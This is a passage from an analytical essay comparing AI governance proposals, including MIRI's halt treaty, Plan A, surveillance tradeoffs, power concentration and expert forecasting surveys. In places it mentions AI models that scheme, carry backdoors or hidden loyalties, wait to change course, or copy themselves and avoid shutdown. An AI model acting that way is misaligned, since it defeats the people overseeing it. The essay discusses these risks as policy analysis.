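The essay also argues that governments would hesitate to make their economies so vulnerable. China might trigger the destruction because its economy depended less on AI than America's did, or an unstable president might do it for unrelated reasons. Radar can detect a missile launch, but experts would probably disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous. Such disagreement is also a problem for MAIM, though Plan A's inspections should reduce it.

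Several readers suggested avoiding the problem by dismantling the chip supply chain, an option Scher and colleagues had rejected. A commenter on the launch post wants governments to destroy many of the chips, the factories and the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. If the deal failed, rebuilding and training new frontier models might take 10–20 years, and diplomats could use that time to restore it. Another commenter notes that China has been trying to build its own advanced lithography machine since about 2019, with a government target of working chips by 2028. Ten years therefore seems plausible for a country starting from almost nothing, although a country that kept its engineers might be faster.

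An author replied that this version of Plan S was "plausibly as good or better than Plan A". That version largely addresses the worry about a sudden return to racing, but it would cause a severe stock market crash and give up the benefits of better AI for much longer.

### Who decides where the ceiling is?

The treaty's main limit is a number, but Plan A requires many judgements about particular methods. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while people use it. This could be very valuable, but it would undermine safety tests, because the model could gain new abilities after passing them. Chinese regulators approve of the work and American ones don't. The American president calls Xi Jinping, and after threatening and yelling at each other, they agree to ban it.

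*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that this is only half of a deal, because it shows each government what the other is doing but leaves them to bargain by force. International agreements normally set up procedures that limit what the parties can fight about, such as the World Trade Organization's system for settling disputes. According to the essay, there is little reason to expect the most powerful countries to make wise decisions without such a procedure, and the plan could lead to regular confrontations like the Cuban missile crisis.

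One author replied that they had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better proposal. They think transparency and the threat of destruction would improve on the present even if governments have to work out everything else as they go. That may be true, but it is a modest claim for a plan that asks both countries to let each other keep the ability to destroy their data centres.

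A commenter on the launch post describes a less dramatic way the rules might fail. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about making its model more pleasant to use. Academics suspect the method has also made the model smarter and write to the American regulator. The regulator has only 200 employees, 50 of whom joined because they worried about an ocean data centre's effect on fish. By the time it has talked to its Indian counterpart, companies in Europe and America have probably copied the method. Months later, tests suggest the method may make models more likely to scheme, and the president has to decide whether to threaten war over an ambiguous test score.

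Everyone in this story can see roughly what is happening, but no one stops it. The commenter doubts that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two, and trusts governments much more to control physical objects such as chips and factories. But a factor of two might be almost enough. If algorithms improve threefold a year, halving that pace reduces the yearly improvement to about 1.7-fold. A hidden project would then need nearly ten years to make up its disadvantage in compute if it had 500,000 chips, or about six years if it had three million.

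Plan A agrees that bad decisions are the most likely way for it to fail. Publication is meant to let academics, courts and rival companies expose mistakes, so that officials don't depend on the companies they regulate for advice. This should help when officials are ignorant, but it helps less when they understand the danger and aren't willing to accept the political consequences of acting.

### A second fear behind Plan A

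The plans differ partly because Plan A treats extreme concentration of power as one of its two main concerns, alongside loss of control. Scher and colleagues also worry about concentrated power, but it shapes their rules less. If misalignment were the only concern, there would be a strong case for keeping algorithms secret. But someone who also feared a coup would want outsiders to see how companies train their models, because that makes secret loyalties much harder to hide. Shared algorithms would also help companies in many countries catch up, so no single company or government would control all the best AI.

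In Armstrong and colleagues' racing model, knowing rivals' capabilities can make a race more dangerous, but rivals can't catch up by copying the leading team. Total research transparency is meant to remove much of the leading team's advantage as well as the secrecy.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* warns that Plan A might concentrate power anyway. Most AI would run in places where governments could physically tap what people asked it, and by then people might use AI for nearly everything, including election campaigns. Plan A lets users of weaker models keep their conversations private, but it caps fully private use at the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips worldwide. A commenter adds that the governments running such a scheme would always have reason to choose a version with fewer protections for everyone else, and thinks only Plan S avoids this.

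The authors replied that surveillance would be worse if the race continued, and that only Plan S could plausibly be less frightening in this respect. They would also accept more private use and drop the ban on new advanced open-weight models, because they think their plan would still work with these changes.

### How does a halt end?

Plan A would use its pause to have human-level AI solve alignment, and it asks what a longer halt would accomplish without such AI. Scher and colleagues would wait for several years of success in alignment research, but this leaves open how people would achieve that success if the problem is as hard as MIRI believes.

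One answer is to make people more intelligent. According to a commenter on the launch post, Yudkowsky considers research on enhancing adult intelligence the top priority after an AI pause. Another commenter, who thinks alignment is far harder than Plan A suggests, argues that a world whose average IQ was three standard deviations higher would have options nobody has thought of yet. People alive now wouldn't need a complete exit plan, because they could leave most of the decision to wiser successors, who might even decide to wait longer.

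The author who replied thinks that raising the whole population's intelligence that much would take at least forty years and probably more than sixty, since most parents would have to accept the technology. If a halt had a 50% risk of breaking down each decade, it would have about a 6% chance of lasting forty years. The author also doubts that intelligence alone would make people careful, because many people racing to build superintelligence today are extremely clever. A smaller group of enhanced researchers could be ready sooner, but they would have to solve alignment and persuade everyone else to wait.

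Supporters of a halt can also hope that politics improves. The commenter who wants to dismantle the chip supply chain points out that France and Germany are on far better terms than they were a century ago. If the great powers of 2126 trusted one another as much as France and Germany do now, they could restart AI development slowly and with less fear of cheating. This requires no breakthrough in genetics, but the halt would have to last until then or be easy to restore when it fails.

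The plans might also be carried out one after the other. Soares doubts that Plan A would work as written, but thinks it could produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to a shutdown. *Five counterintuitive insights* similarly says that better evidence of misalignment could lead to a more stable halt. For that to happen, leaders would have to recognise the warning in time and give up AI that had just made their countries enormously rich.

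## What does each set of bans look like to someone who fears a different danger?

Switching to a shutdown would require governments powerful enough to enforce it, which is a serious drawback for anyone whose worst fear is an all-powerful government. Many of the bans in these proposals have the same problem, because they reduce one danger by giving somebody powers that other people fear more than that danger.

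### Rating the dangers

In May 2025, Barnett and Scher rated how much of each danger would remain under four possible global responses to advanced AI. They use "Off Switch" to mean the legal and technical systems needed to stop dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. Governments could build these systems before deciding whether to halt. "Light-Touch" means leaving AI development mostly to private companies, much as in 2025.

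| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

These ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, based on general descriptions of the scenarios. The halt has the lowest rating in every column, though on misuse and lock-in it ties for lowest. Someone who accepted the whole table would therefore never find another scenario safer, but they might still reject a halt because it would be hard to bring about and would delay the benefits of AI. By these ratings, a person who feared only terrorists would be as safe with a US National Project as with a halt, and a person who feared only permanent dictatorship would be as safe with Light-Touch.

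Several of the ratings are open to dispute:

- Lock-in under a halt (mid): MIRI considers the danger of dictatorship relatively low if countries build the Off Switch together, but Barnett and Scher still give a halt the same rating as Light-Touch.
- Lock-in under Light-Touch (mid): MIRI thinks dispersed development makes authoritarian rule slightly less likely than a national project would, though it could magnify existing inequalities.
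- War under a halt (low): this rating assumes cooperation. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted permits attacks on countries that keep building, so the risk is low only if few countries refuse or if they give way in time.
- Misuse under a US National Project (low): the government would keep its models away from terrorists. If officials turned the models on their own citizens, that harm would probably belong under lock-in.

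The columns also combine harms of very different sizes. A commenter on the paper's summary pointed out that misuse could be a cyberattack that costs a billion dollars, an attack that kills ten million people, or human extinction. War has a similar range. Another commenter replied that readers can decide which column matters most, and that people concerned with the distant future would probably put loss of control first and lock-in second. That helps readers compare columns, but not the harms within one. A rule that prevented a thousand ransomware attacks and no pandemics could improve the misuse rating without doing much about the worst cases.

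### The power to enforce a halt

The surveillance a halt needs depends on what it restricts. Inspectors can count chips in a data centre without learning much about anyone's private life, but enforcing a ban on research means watching people. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, supports building the ability to restrain AI development. But he calls the surveillance needed to be highly confident that nobody is secretly improving algorithms "extremely scary", and much scarier than monitoring chips.

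Scher and colleagues would let American and Chinese officials interview AI researchers, track who employs them and place auditors in high-risk organisations. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge. Watching 5,000 specialists would be a limited intrusion, but if somebody discovered how to build dangerous AI on ordinary computers, governments would have a reason to watch millions of people.

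A regulator within one country can approve a technology without controlling it. Carlsmith's example is the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft but doesn't build any. No comparable neutral body exists internationally, so the power to stop other people's AI could easily end up with whoever has the best AI. Carlsmith worries most about a halt that one country enforces through military dominance, or that merges all development into a single project.

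Existing surveillance systems give some reason for this worry. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares several, and the most centralised are IJOP, a Chinese policing platform used in Xinjiang, and Sfera, Moscow's facial recognition system. Centralised systems suit authoritarian governments because few institutions can veto what they do. But dispersing control causes other problems. The American company Flock Safety runs a network of licence-plate readers for many separate police forces, neighbourhoods and businesses. Nobody is clearly responsible for abuses, the company can't detect them, and the network would be hard to dismantle.

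Scher and colleagues try to limit the enforcers of their treaty in several ways:

- Shared control: the United States and China can each veto decisions by the technical body.
- Narrow mandates: inspectors may make at most 20 challenge inspections, or visits to suspected sites, in any country each year. The inspected country must approve the team, and a researcher's home government may oversee interviews.
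- Private ownership: companies keep their chips and can go on using them for permitted work.
- Regular review: all members meet every three years to assess how the treaty is working.

A challenge inspection needs the agreement of the whole Executive Council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. This veto protects both from harassment, but it leaves each relying on its spies and ultimately on force. Other countries have no veto. The technical body must pass everything it learns to Washington and Beijing, and those two governments can amend the treaty without anyone else's consent. A Brazilian who fears concentrated power may not be much reassured by having two enforcers instead of one.

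Withdrawal rules create a similar conflict. To keep an institution from becoming entrenched, Carlsmith suggests sunset clauses, which make its powers expire, along with transparency rules and several independent oversight bodies. Scher and colleagues instead chose an unlimited term and would require a country that leaves to give up its large chip clusters. They also mention a stricter option, in which the United States and China install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's chips. Making withdrawal nearly impossible would deter countries from leaving in order to race, but it would also trap members even when the enforcers have become the greater danger.

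Domestic institutions could provide some protection. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes dividing authority over AI along federal lines and creating independent oversight bodies that can issue subpoenas. Such a body could make an American agency reveal which researchers it had been watching and why. It could do little about a Chinese agency, and no international court has that power over either country's intelligence services. Barnett and Scher list how to protect the Off Switch from illegitimate power grabs as an open research question.

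### Would ten people rule otherwise?

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse parts of their treaty, but argue that the alternative is worse. They expect that, on the present course, a private company, perhaps in partnership with government agencies, will build superintelligence with very little public oversight. If it were aligned, "perhaps 1-10 individuals" would control it. They argue that a halt would prevent this and give people time to set up better institutions.

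The argument assumes that alignment succeeds. MIRI expects alignment to fail, in which case the AI would have the power and the ten people would have none. The argument is therefore most useful for persuading people who are more optimistic about alignment than MIRI is.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose ten people with an aligned superintelligence would have a 50% chance of becoming permanent dictators, and a halt has a 1% chance each year of turning into a permanent dictatorship, or about 26% over thirty years.

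| Chance that alignment succeeds without a halt | Loss of control without a halt | Dictatorship without a halt | Dictatorship under a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 45% | 26% |
| 10% | 90% | 5% | 26% |

The optimist in the top row has good reason to accept the reply because a halt reduces the risk of dictatorship. For the pessimist, a halt increases that risk fivefold but is still worth having because it avoids a 90% chance of losing control. The optimist might also find a less drastic remedy. If safeguards against coups cut the ten people's chance of becoming dictators from 50% to 20%, the risk without a halt would fall to 18%, below the risk with a halt.

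The estimate of one to ten people also assumes that a single company gets far enough ahead to ignore everyone else. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* considers that a serious possibility but gives reasons it might not happen. Automating AI research might speed it up only slightly, and voters, journalists and powerful people would resist losing their influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power alone doesn't establish that a catastrophe will follow. Someone who predicts one has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why nobody can correct it. Critics of a halt need to explain the same things when they predict that inspectors will become tyrants.

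MIRI's publications differ somewhat on this comparison. In May 2025 Barnett and Scher gave a halt and Light-Touch the same rating for lock-in, but in November Scher and colleagues wrote that the default course carried "far greater authoritarianism risk" than their treaty. Both claims can be true if Light-Touch doesn't last. Barnett and Scher expect governments to become more involved as AI gains military importance, and if that led to a US National Project, the lock-in rating would rise to high.

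A halt may only postpone the problem of who controls superintelligence. Scher and colleagues include a cautious, globally monitored AI development project among the possible conditions for lifting the halt. If there is only one such project, the person or group running it might control the first aligned superintelligence. Decades of preparation could produce much better checks on that person or group, but the treaty doesn't specify what they would be.

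### Who keeps access to the best models?

In Barnett and Scher's table, moving from Light-Touch to a US National Project lowers the risk of misuse from high to low but raises the risk of lock-in from mid to high. A company makes the same tradeoff on a smaller scale whenever it withholds a dangerous model from the public but keeps using it internally.

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) objected early to this trade, arguing that access limits would leave the most powerful models to groups rich enough to train them or unscrupulous enough to steal them, and that these groups could become more powerful than any state. It recommends supporting open-source development instead. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, is more worried about misuse and accepts that advanced AI could help people carry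 out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, but objects that a handful of private companies are increasingly deciding who can work on frontier AI.

Open models may not disperse power very much. In "Engineering the future", a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep The Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre points out that free operating systems haven't ended the dominance of Microsoft, Apple and Google. A company with a million chips can also get far more work out of an open model than a user with one chip can. Publishing a dangerous model might greatly increase misuse while making companies only slightly less powerful.

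Concentrating AI development in one developer has some advantages for safety, since that developer has nobody to race against and fewer people can misuse its models. But 80,000 Hours warns that the struggle to become the sole developer might make everyone more reckless. Restraining one powerful group can also help another. Stricter government oversight, for example, makes it harder for a company to seize power but may make it easier for officials.

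Like Forethought, 80,000 Hours would share the most dangerous capabilities with several trusted parties. A simple model shows why several might be better than one or many. Suppose that *k* institutions can use a dangerous model. Each has a 2% chance per year of trying to seize power with it, and each of the others has an independent 50% chance of stopping the attempt. The yearly chance of a successful seizure is then roughly

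*k* × 2% × 0.5^(*k*−1).

Suppose also that each institution adds a 0.2% yearly chance that terrorists steal the model.

| Institutions with access | Seizure of power | Theft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 2% | 0.4% | 2.4% |
| 6 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 2% | 2% |

A second institution doesn't help, because it adds a possible plotter as well as a guard. Six are safer than one or ten. But if each institution added a 1% chance of theft, a single holder would be safest. People who disagree about security will therefore disagree about sharing, even if they fear both dangers equally. The model also assumes that the institutions act independently. If they conspired, or relied on the same compromised AI to watch one another, six would be no safer than one.

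Other proposals would change who builds the models. Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, reject the choice between a few dominant laboratories and powerful open models without adequate oversight, and want decentralised innovation with serious attention to safety. Konwinski calls for a research commons with enough resources to compete with the companies. Aguirre suggests public or nonprofit developers, access that depends on how risky a system is, and a public fund that would own shares in AI companies and pay dividends to citizens.

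Each of these leaves part of the problem in place. A commons that competed at the frontier would have models as dangerous as the companies' and would have to decide whom to turn away. Dividends would spread the money without giving citizens much say over how anyone used the AI. A state developer would shift power from companies to the state, which someone who mainly fears the state would consider a step backwards.

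### Openness and hidden projects

80,000 Hours and Forethought both want AI companies to disclose what their AI can do, because secrecy makes a seizure of power harder to resist. But openness as complete as Plan A's would also let hidden projects copy methods they would otherwise have to develop themselves.

Carlsmith calculates that if the leading developer paused, a hidden project with a tenth of its compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. The calculation uses the same estimate of algorithmic progress as Scher and colleagues, which is uncertain enough that the smaller project might need from under three years to nearly eight. Carlsmith expects methods to improve more slowly during a pause, but continued publication would counteract the slowdown.

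Complete secrecy isn't practical if AI development is ever to resume, because a developer would have to present a safety case, a detailed argument that the system is safe, before taking a risky step. A national regulator could read it in confidence, but an international regulator would probably employ people from rival countries. Carlsmith expects the United States to assume that anything Chinese staff saw would leak immediately, perhaps to a hidden project. Sharing everything openly would avoid arguments about leaks, but the leading country would lose its advantage in algorithms.

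That loss divides people who fear autocracy. Someone afraid of an American coup might welcome other countries being able to catch up, while someone afraid of permanent Chinese dominance would see the same openness as helping an authoritarian government. Carlsmith thinks people discussing AI safety have been too unwilling to admit this trade-off.

The usual compromise is to allow inspection without publication. Under the treaty, inspectors would read a developer's code and data under supervision and could not take data away from the training site. The technical body would test models without giving other countries access to them. Scher and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which protects industrial secrets but publishes regular reports on nuclear developments. These safeguards protect data better than ideas, since an inspector can't memorize a trillion weights but may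 well remember a clever training method.

Confidential inspection is also less useful against a coup than against a dangerous training run. The draft treaty would give foreign inspectors less physical access to sites that matter to national security, and a military plot might well use those sites. The head of the technical body may publish detailed findings to reduce the risk of human extinction, but the draft gives no similar permission to expose an abuse of power. It protects whistleblowers who report breaches of the treaty or serious extinction risks, but it doesn't clearly protect an official who reveals that a government is using the treaty's surveillance against its political opponents.

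Some checks help with both fears. 80,000 Hours notes that alignment audits make it harder for people or AI systems to tamper with a model's goals. An auditor could look for misalignment and secret loyalties in one visit without publishing how the company trained the model. The public would still have to trust the auditor, because the evidence would stay inside the company.

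## How much of the disagreement do threat models explain?

If one audit can look for both misaligned goals and secret loyalties, whether a dangerous AI acts for itself or for a person may matter less than it seems. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on research done at OpenAI, Ngo (2024) proposed dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. That would undermine any explanation of a proposal's bans based on which of the two its authors fear. Other possible explanations include what the authors think governments can enforce, how many powers they expect there to be, and whom they work for.

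### Coalitions instead of misuse and misalignment

Today people mostly use AI as a tool. As AI systems become agents, misusing one will largely mean telling it to do something harmful by itself. Ngo argues that events after that instruction look much the same as they would if the AI had chosen the goal.

The defences overlap too. A company has to monitor its AI for one threat and its users for the other, but it can use much of the same equipment for both. Researchers also have to find the inputs that would make a model behave completely differently, whether somebody has planted a hidden trigger (a backdoor) or the model is misaligned and waiting for the right moment to change course.

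Ngo thinks who is acting matters more. He points out that military programmes have probably built most of the worst bioweapons, though people usually discuss AI-designed bioweapons as a threat from terrorists using open models. A state would have capable AI whether or not anyone published the weights, so someone who fears states might want more open models, to help defenders. Similarly, a misaligned AI on one server in the Bahamas is a very different problem from one that a major military has deployed widely.

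Ngo's replacement is the "misaligned coalition", a group of people and AI systems trying to seize power illegitimately, such as a terrorist group or a law-breaking corporation. The people or the AIs might be in charge, or nobody might know which, but Ngo thinks the remedy is usually the same. The category also covers a company head who uses the company's own model to take over a country, which Google DeepMind's definition of misuse leaves out.

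The definition suggests some bans, though Ngo doesn't list any. Nobody, including the developer, would be allowed to plant a hidden loyalty in a model or run very capable AI without monitoring. AI systems would have to refuse to help any group take power illegally. These rules resemble Forethought's rules against coups. The category doesn't by itself forbid training a more capable model, because a system that doesn't exist yet can't belong to a coalition. Someone who expected every superintelligence to seek power would add that ban, but only because of that belief about alignment.

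The category also doesn't settle whether companies may publish their models' weights. The threat from small coalitions is a reason to keep dangerous models away from the public, while the threat from large ones is a reason to spread them. Ngo acknowledges this divide between people worried about decentralisation and people worried about centralisation, and hopes that AI safety won't split into two camps over it. So even if everyone adopted Ngo's terms, the bans they proposed would still depend partly on whether they feared small or large groups.

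The word "illegitimate" is also hard to apply. Aschenbrenner's national project might be entirely legal in the United States and still look to the Chinese government like the world's largest misaligned coalition. Gradual disempowerment can happen without a coalition, since the people who hand over their influence are mostly obeying the law.

### Five American proposals with similar fears

A better test is to compare proposals whose authors fear roughly the same thing. At Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Mina Narayanan, Jessica Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance at the Frontier*, took apart five American proposals from 2023 and 2024:

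- OpenAI's account of its own approach to frontier risk.
- "Zero Trust AI Governance", by the AI Now Institute and two other civil society groups.
- "Frontier AI Regulation", a paper by 24 scholars.
- SB-1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed.
- A framework by four US senators for reducing extreme risks.

For each proposal, they asked why to govern AI, what to govern, who should do it and how. They then looked for assumptions, meaning conditions that must hold for the proposal to work. A proposal that relies on outside auditors, for example, assumes that enough competent auditors exist and can get access to the models. An assumption counted as shared if at least two proposals made it.

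The proposals overlapped most on institutions. All five assumed that safety standards, company disclosures, and information sharing between developers, users and government were necessary or useful. Four depended on the government having enough technical talent, and four on a working system of outside audits. Narayanan and colleagues note that neither is guaranteed.

There was much less agreement about techniques. Preventing the theft of models, watermarking AI output, tracing harms back to an AI and monitoring the use of computing power each appeared in only two or three proposals, and not always the same ones. The scholars' paper and SB-1047 were both meant to prevent catastrophes, but only the paper would require licences for some models. SB-1047 alone assumed that a developer could completely shut down a model. Narayanan and colleagues warn policymakers not to group people by their views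 of the risks.

Different threat models explain some of the disagreement. Zero Trust, which focuses on consumer protection and civil rights, was the only proposal that didn't assume it was valuable to track frontier risks before they cause harm. But threat models don't explain how OpenAI's proposal differed from the others. It shared their concern about catastrophe, but it alone gave industry the main responsibility for oversight, and it put more of its safeguards at deployment than during development. OpenAI's position may explain this better, since a company describing its own practices will naturally describe things a company can do.

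The study can't establish how much of the disagreement threat models explain in general, because most of the five proposals described similar threats and none was a plan for the world after AGI. When a proposal lacks an assumption, it may simply not discuss the subject, so some of the apparent disagreement may not be real.

### What would change MIRI's mind?

Few organisations publish a list of the beliefs their plan depends on. Barnett and Scher published one in an appendix to their May 2025 research agenda. Seven of its twelve headings are mainly about danger, and three are mainly about what governments will agree to or can enforce. The other two compare a halt with its alternatives, so they depend on both kinds of belief.

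| Subject | What Barnett and Scher assume | Kind of belief |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility of a halt | Enough countries could agree to a long halt, and controls on chips and research could enforce it | Agreement and enforcement |
| American awareness | The US government will eventually take advanced AI seriously | Agreement |
| Chinese awareness | China will notice American progress and respond | Agreement |
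| Power of AI | AI can match and exceed people at every intellectual task, with effects as large as the Industrial Revolution's | Danger |
| Timelines | Catastrophic systems are years or decades away, and AI will go from human level to superhuman in under ten years | Danger |
| Alignment | It is a hard technical problem | Danger |
| Defence | It will often fail, particularly against biological weapons | Danger |
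| Winning a race | Nobody wins, because the superintelligence will probably be misaligned | Danger |
| Decisive advantage | It is neither trivially easy nor impossible | Danger |
| Conflict | The United States might seek dominance, and China might threaten war in response | Danger |

Most of the list is about danger, but Barnett and Scher put feasibility first and call it the most important. They are right that it could change the plan on its own. Someone who accepted all seven beliefs about danger but doubted that a halt would last could end up much closer to Plan A. Beliefs about danger could also change the plan, because someone who thought a halt was easy to enforce but alignment was easy to solve would have little reason to want a halt.

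Some of the beliefs affect both how serious the threat seems and how feasible an agreement is. Short timelines bring the danger closer and leave less time to negotiate a treaty. Chinese awareness makes an agreement possible, but it also makes a threat of war more likely. Pessimism about defence affects feasibility too, because governments that can't protect themselves from a small hidden project need much stricter inspections.

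### Eight weeks of argument

If people disagree about danger because they haven't heard one another's arguments, a long discussion should bring them closer. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes one such discussion, held in April and May 2023. The institute recruited 22 people, 11 for a "concerned" group and 11 for a "sceptical" one. The concerned participants were all experts in the field, referred by the effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and the other two were experts in the field.

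The sceptics and the concerned participants spent eight weeks reading background material, arguing online and on video calls, and making forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The main forecast was the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation would never recover.

| Median forecast | Before | After |
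|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The argument probably moved people even less than these numbers suggest. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited the growing attention policymakers and the public were paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. That is a belief about how governments and society will respond, and it lowered their estimate of the danger. So a person's threat model may already include a view of feasibility, because someone who expects the world to react in time will fear the same technology less.

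Misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Both groups also thought powerful AI was likely. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

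Participants also looked for cruxes that would be resolved by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. AI's near-term economic effects, which people often argue about, were not a strong crux.

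An example from the institute shows why even a good crux resolves little of the disagreement. A sceptic who puts the risk at 1% considers an event that has a 20% chance of happening. The sceptic's forecast would rise to about 3.4% if the event happened and fall to about 0.4% if it didn't. Either change is large relative to 1%, but even the higher forecast is far below 20%.

This stubbornness may have little to do with AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in such projects whether they or their opponent had changed their beliefs. About 34% described some change, 24% described none, and 41% gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated".

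People with different forecasts may also support the same policies. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should produce the same response as a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". The groups' forecasts of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years were much closer, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned. But the participants forecast risks and did not choose among bans, so the project shows why people differ about danger but not how much that difference affects what they would forbid.

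### Larger panels

The institute has since run a regular survey, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the total variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half. Even if every expert adopted the same forecast, they would still be very unsure which plan was best.

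The panel's opinions change slowly. In April and May 2026 it again answered a question from the previous summer about how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale that puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer. The experts' average rose by only 0.2, to 8.06, during nine months of rapid progress.

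The experts also expected AGI much later than most people who write these plans do. They gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, with a median date of 2050 if that happened. Plan A is about delaying superintelligence from 2030. People who write such plans are therefore unusual even among experts, perhaps because someone who expects AGI in 2050 sees less need to write one now. The panel may be too cautious, though. It predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. On 8 May METR had already measured a model at 3.1 hours.

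The next survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), covered the risk of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progressed slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progressed rapidly, so a belief about speed can make someone's estimate of the risk five times as high. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before a very large one happened, which is again partly a belief about politics.

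Two other surveys separately measured beliefs that might affect bans. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked experts to choose the three risks, out of 24, that worried them most for the five years to 2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, at 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power, at 23.5%. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%, so even the top risk was chosen only about twice as often as chance would predict. The experts' fears therefore varied enough to explain many different bans, if fear determined them.

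The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, asked a different group how many actors would be able to build frontier AI in 2035. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports 362 responses from April to June 2026. About 46% expected the ability to stay with a few actors and 54% expected it to spread to dozens. Only 10% gave an answer near the middle. Brandt and Segal's *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* suggests that the split may be technical, with some respondents expecting the best AI to keep needing enormous computing power and others expecting breakthroughs to make it cheap. If so, two people can fear the same thing and still expect very different numbers of actors to be able to build frontier AI.

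The respondents agreed much more about governance, which over 80% expected to be fragmented. That is a poor outlook for a worldwide treaty, though more than 70% thought a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent. The survey drew on CFR's membership and partner institutions, and 84% of those who gave a location were in North America, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese officials would accept.

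### Do people disagree about values?

Authors might also want different bans because they care about different things. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) tested this idea on interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, using several language models to break each guest's argument into premises. They compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and looked for the root disagreements, those that would remain if the others were resolved.

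On average, 40% of the root disagreements between opposing arguments were about what causes what, 26% were about forecasts, 19% were about present facts, and only 11% were about values. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both treat human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and about whether people could recover from a failure.

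This is good evidence that threat models explain much of the disagreement about how dangerous AI is, but weaker evidence that they explain disagreement about bans, because the guests were mostly arguing over whether to worry. Values may matter more once people have to choose a remedy. In Delaney's analysis of mutual sabotage, for instance, the choice depends partly on how an American would feel about sharing the future with China. Another limit is that the human check covered only the models' extraction of arguments, not the later sorting of disagreements into types. The two reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments.

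### Nine documents compared

To test the explanation directly, we can first set out what each fear should lead a proposal to restrict. Fear of misalignment should lead to a ban on anyone building more capable AI. Fear of misuse should lead to lasting limits on access, and fear of concentrated power to a ban on anyone's sole control. Fear of war should lead to a ban on first strikes, and fear of competition to limits on racing or automation. In the last column, "yes" means the main bans match the prediction, "partly" means some do, and "no" means none do. A dash means the document takes no clear position.

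| Document | Main threat | Powers expected | View of defence | View of feasibility | Acts banned | Does the threat predict the ban? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | Misalignment | Two leading powers | Often too late | Inspectors can enforce a halt, but political will is lacking | Large training runs and some research | Yes |
| Sanders and Casar's Act | Misalignment, some misuse | – | – | A national ban can come before a treaty | Superintelligence and its precursors | Yes |
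| Forethought's report on coups | Concentrated power | One project may pull far ahead | Defenders should get hacking tools first | Leaders could remove some safeguards | Exclusive access and secret loyalties | Yes |
| Mazarr's plan | War over AI | Several | Protected data centres can survive attacks | Pledges are possible, but trust is low | Pre-emptive attacks | Yes |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' strategy | Rival states, terrorists and uncontrolled AI | Several | Attackers have the advantage in biology | Deterrence needs no treaty | Bids for dominance and the spread of dangerous AI | Partly |
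| Plan A | Misalignment and concentrated power | Two leading powers | AI may help prevent other disasters | A full halt would probably collapse | Runaway explosions and secret research | Partly |
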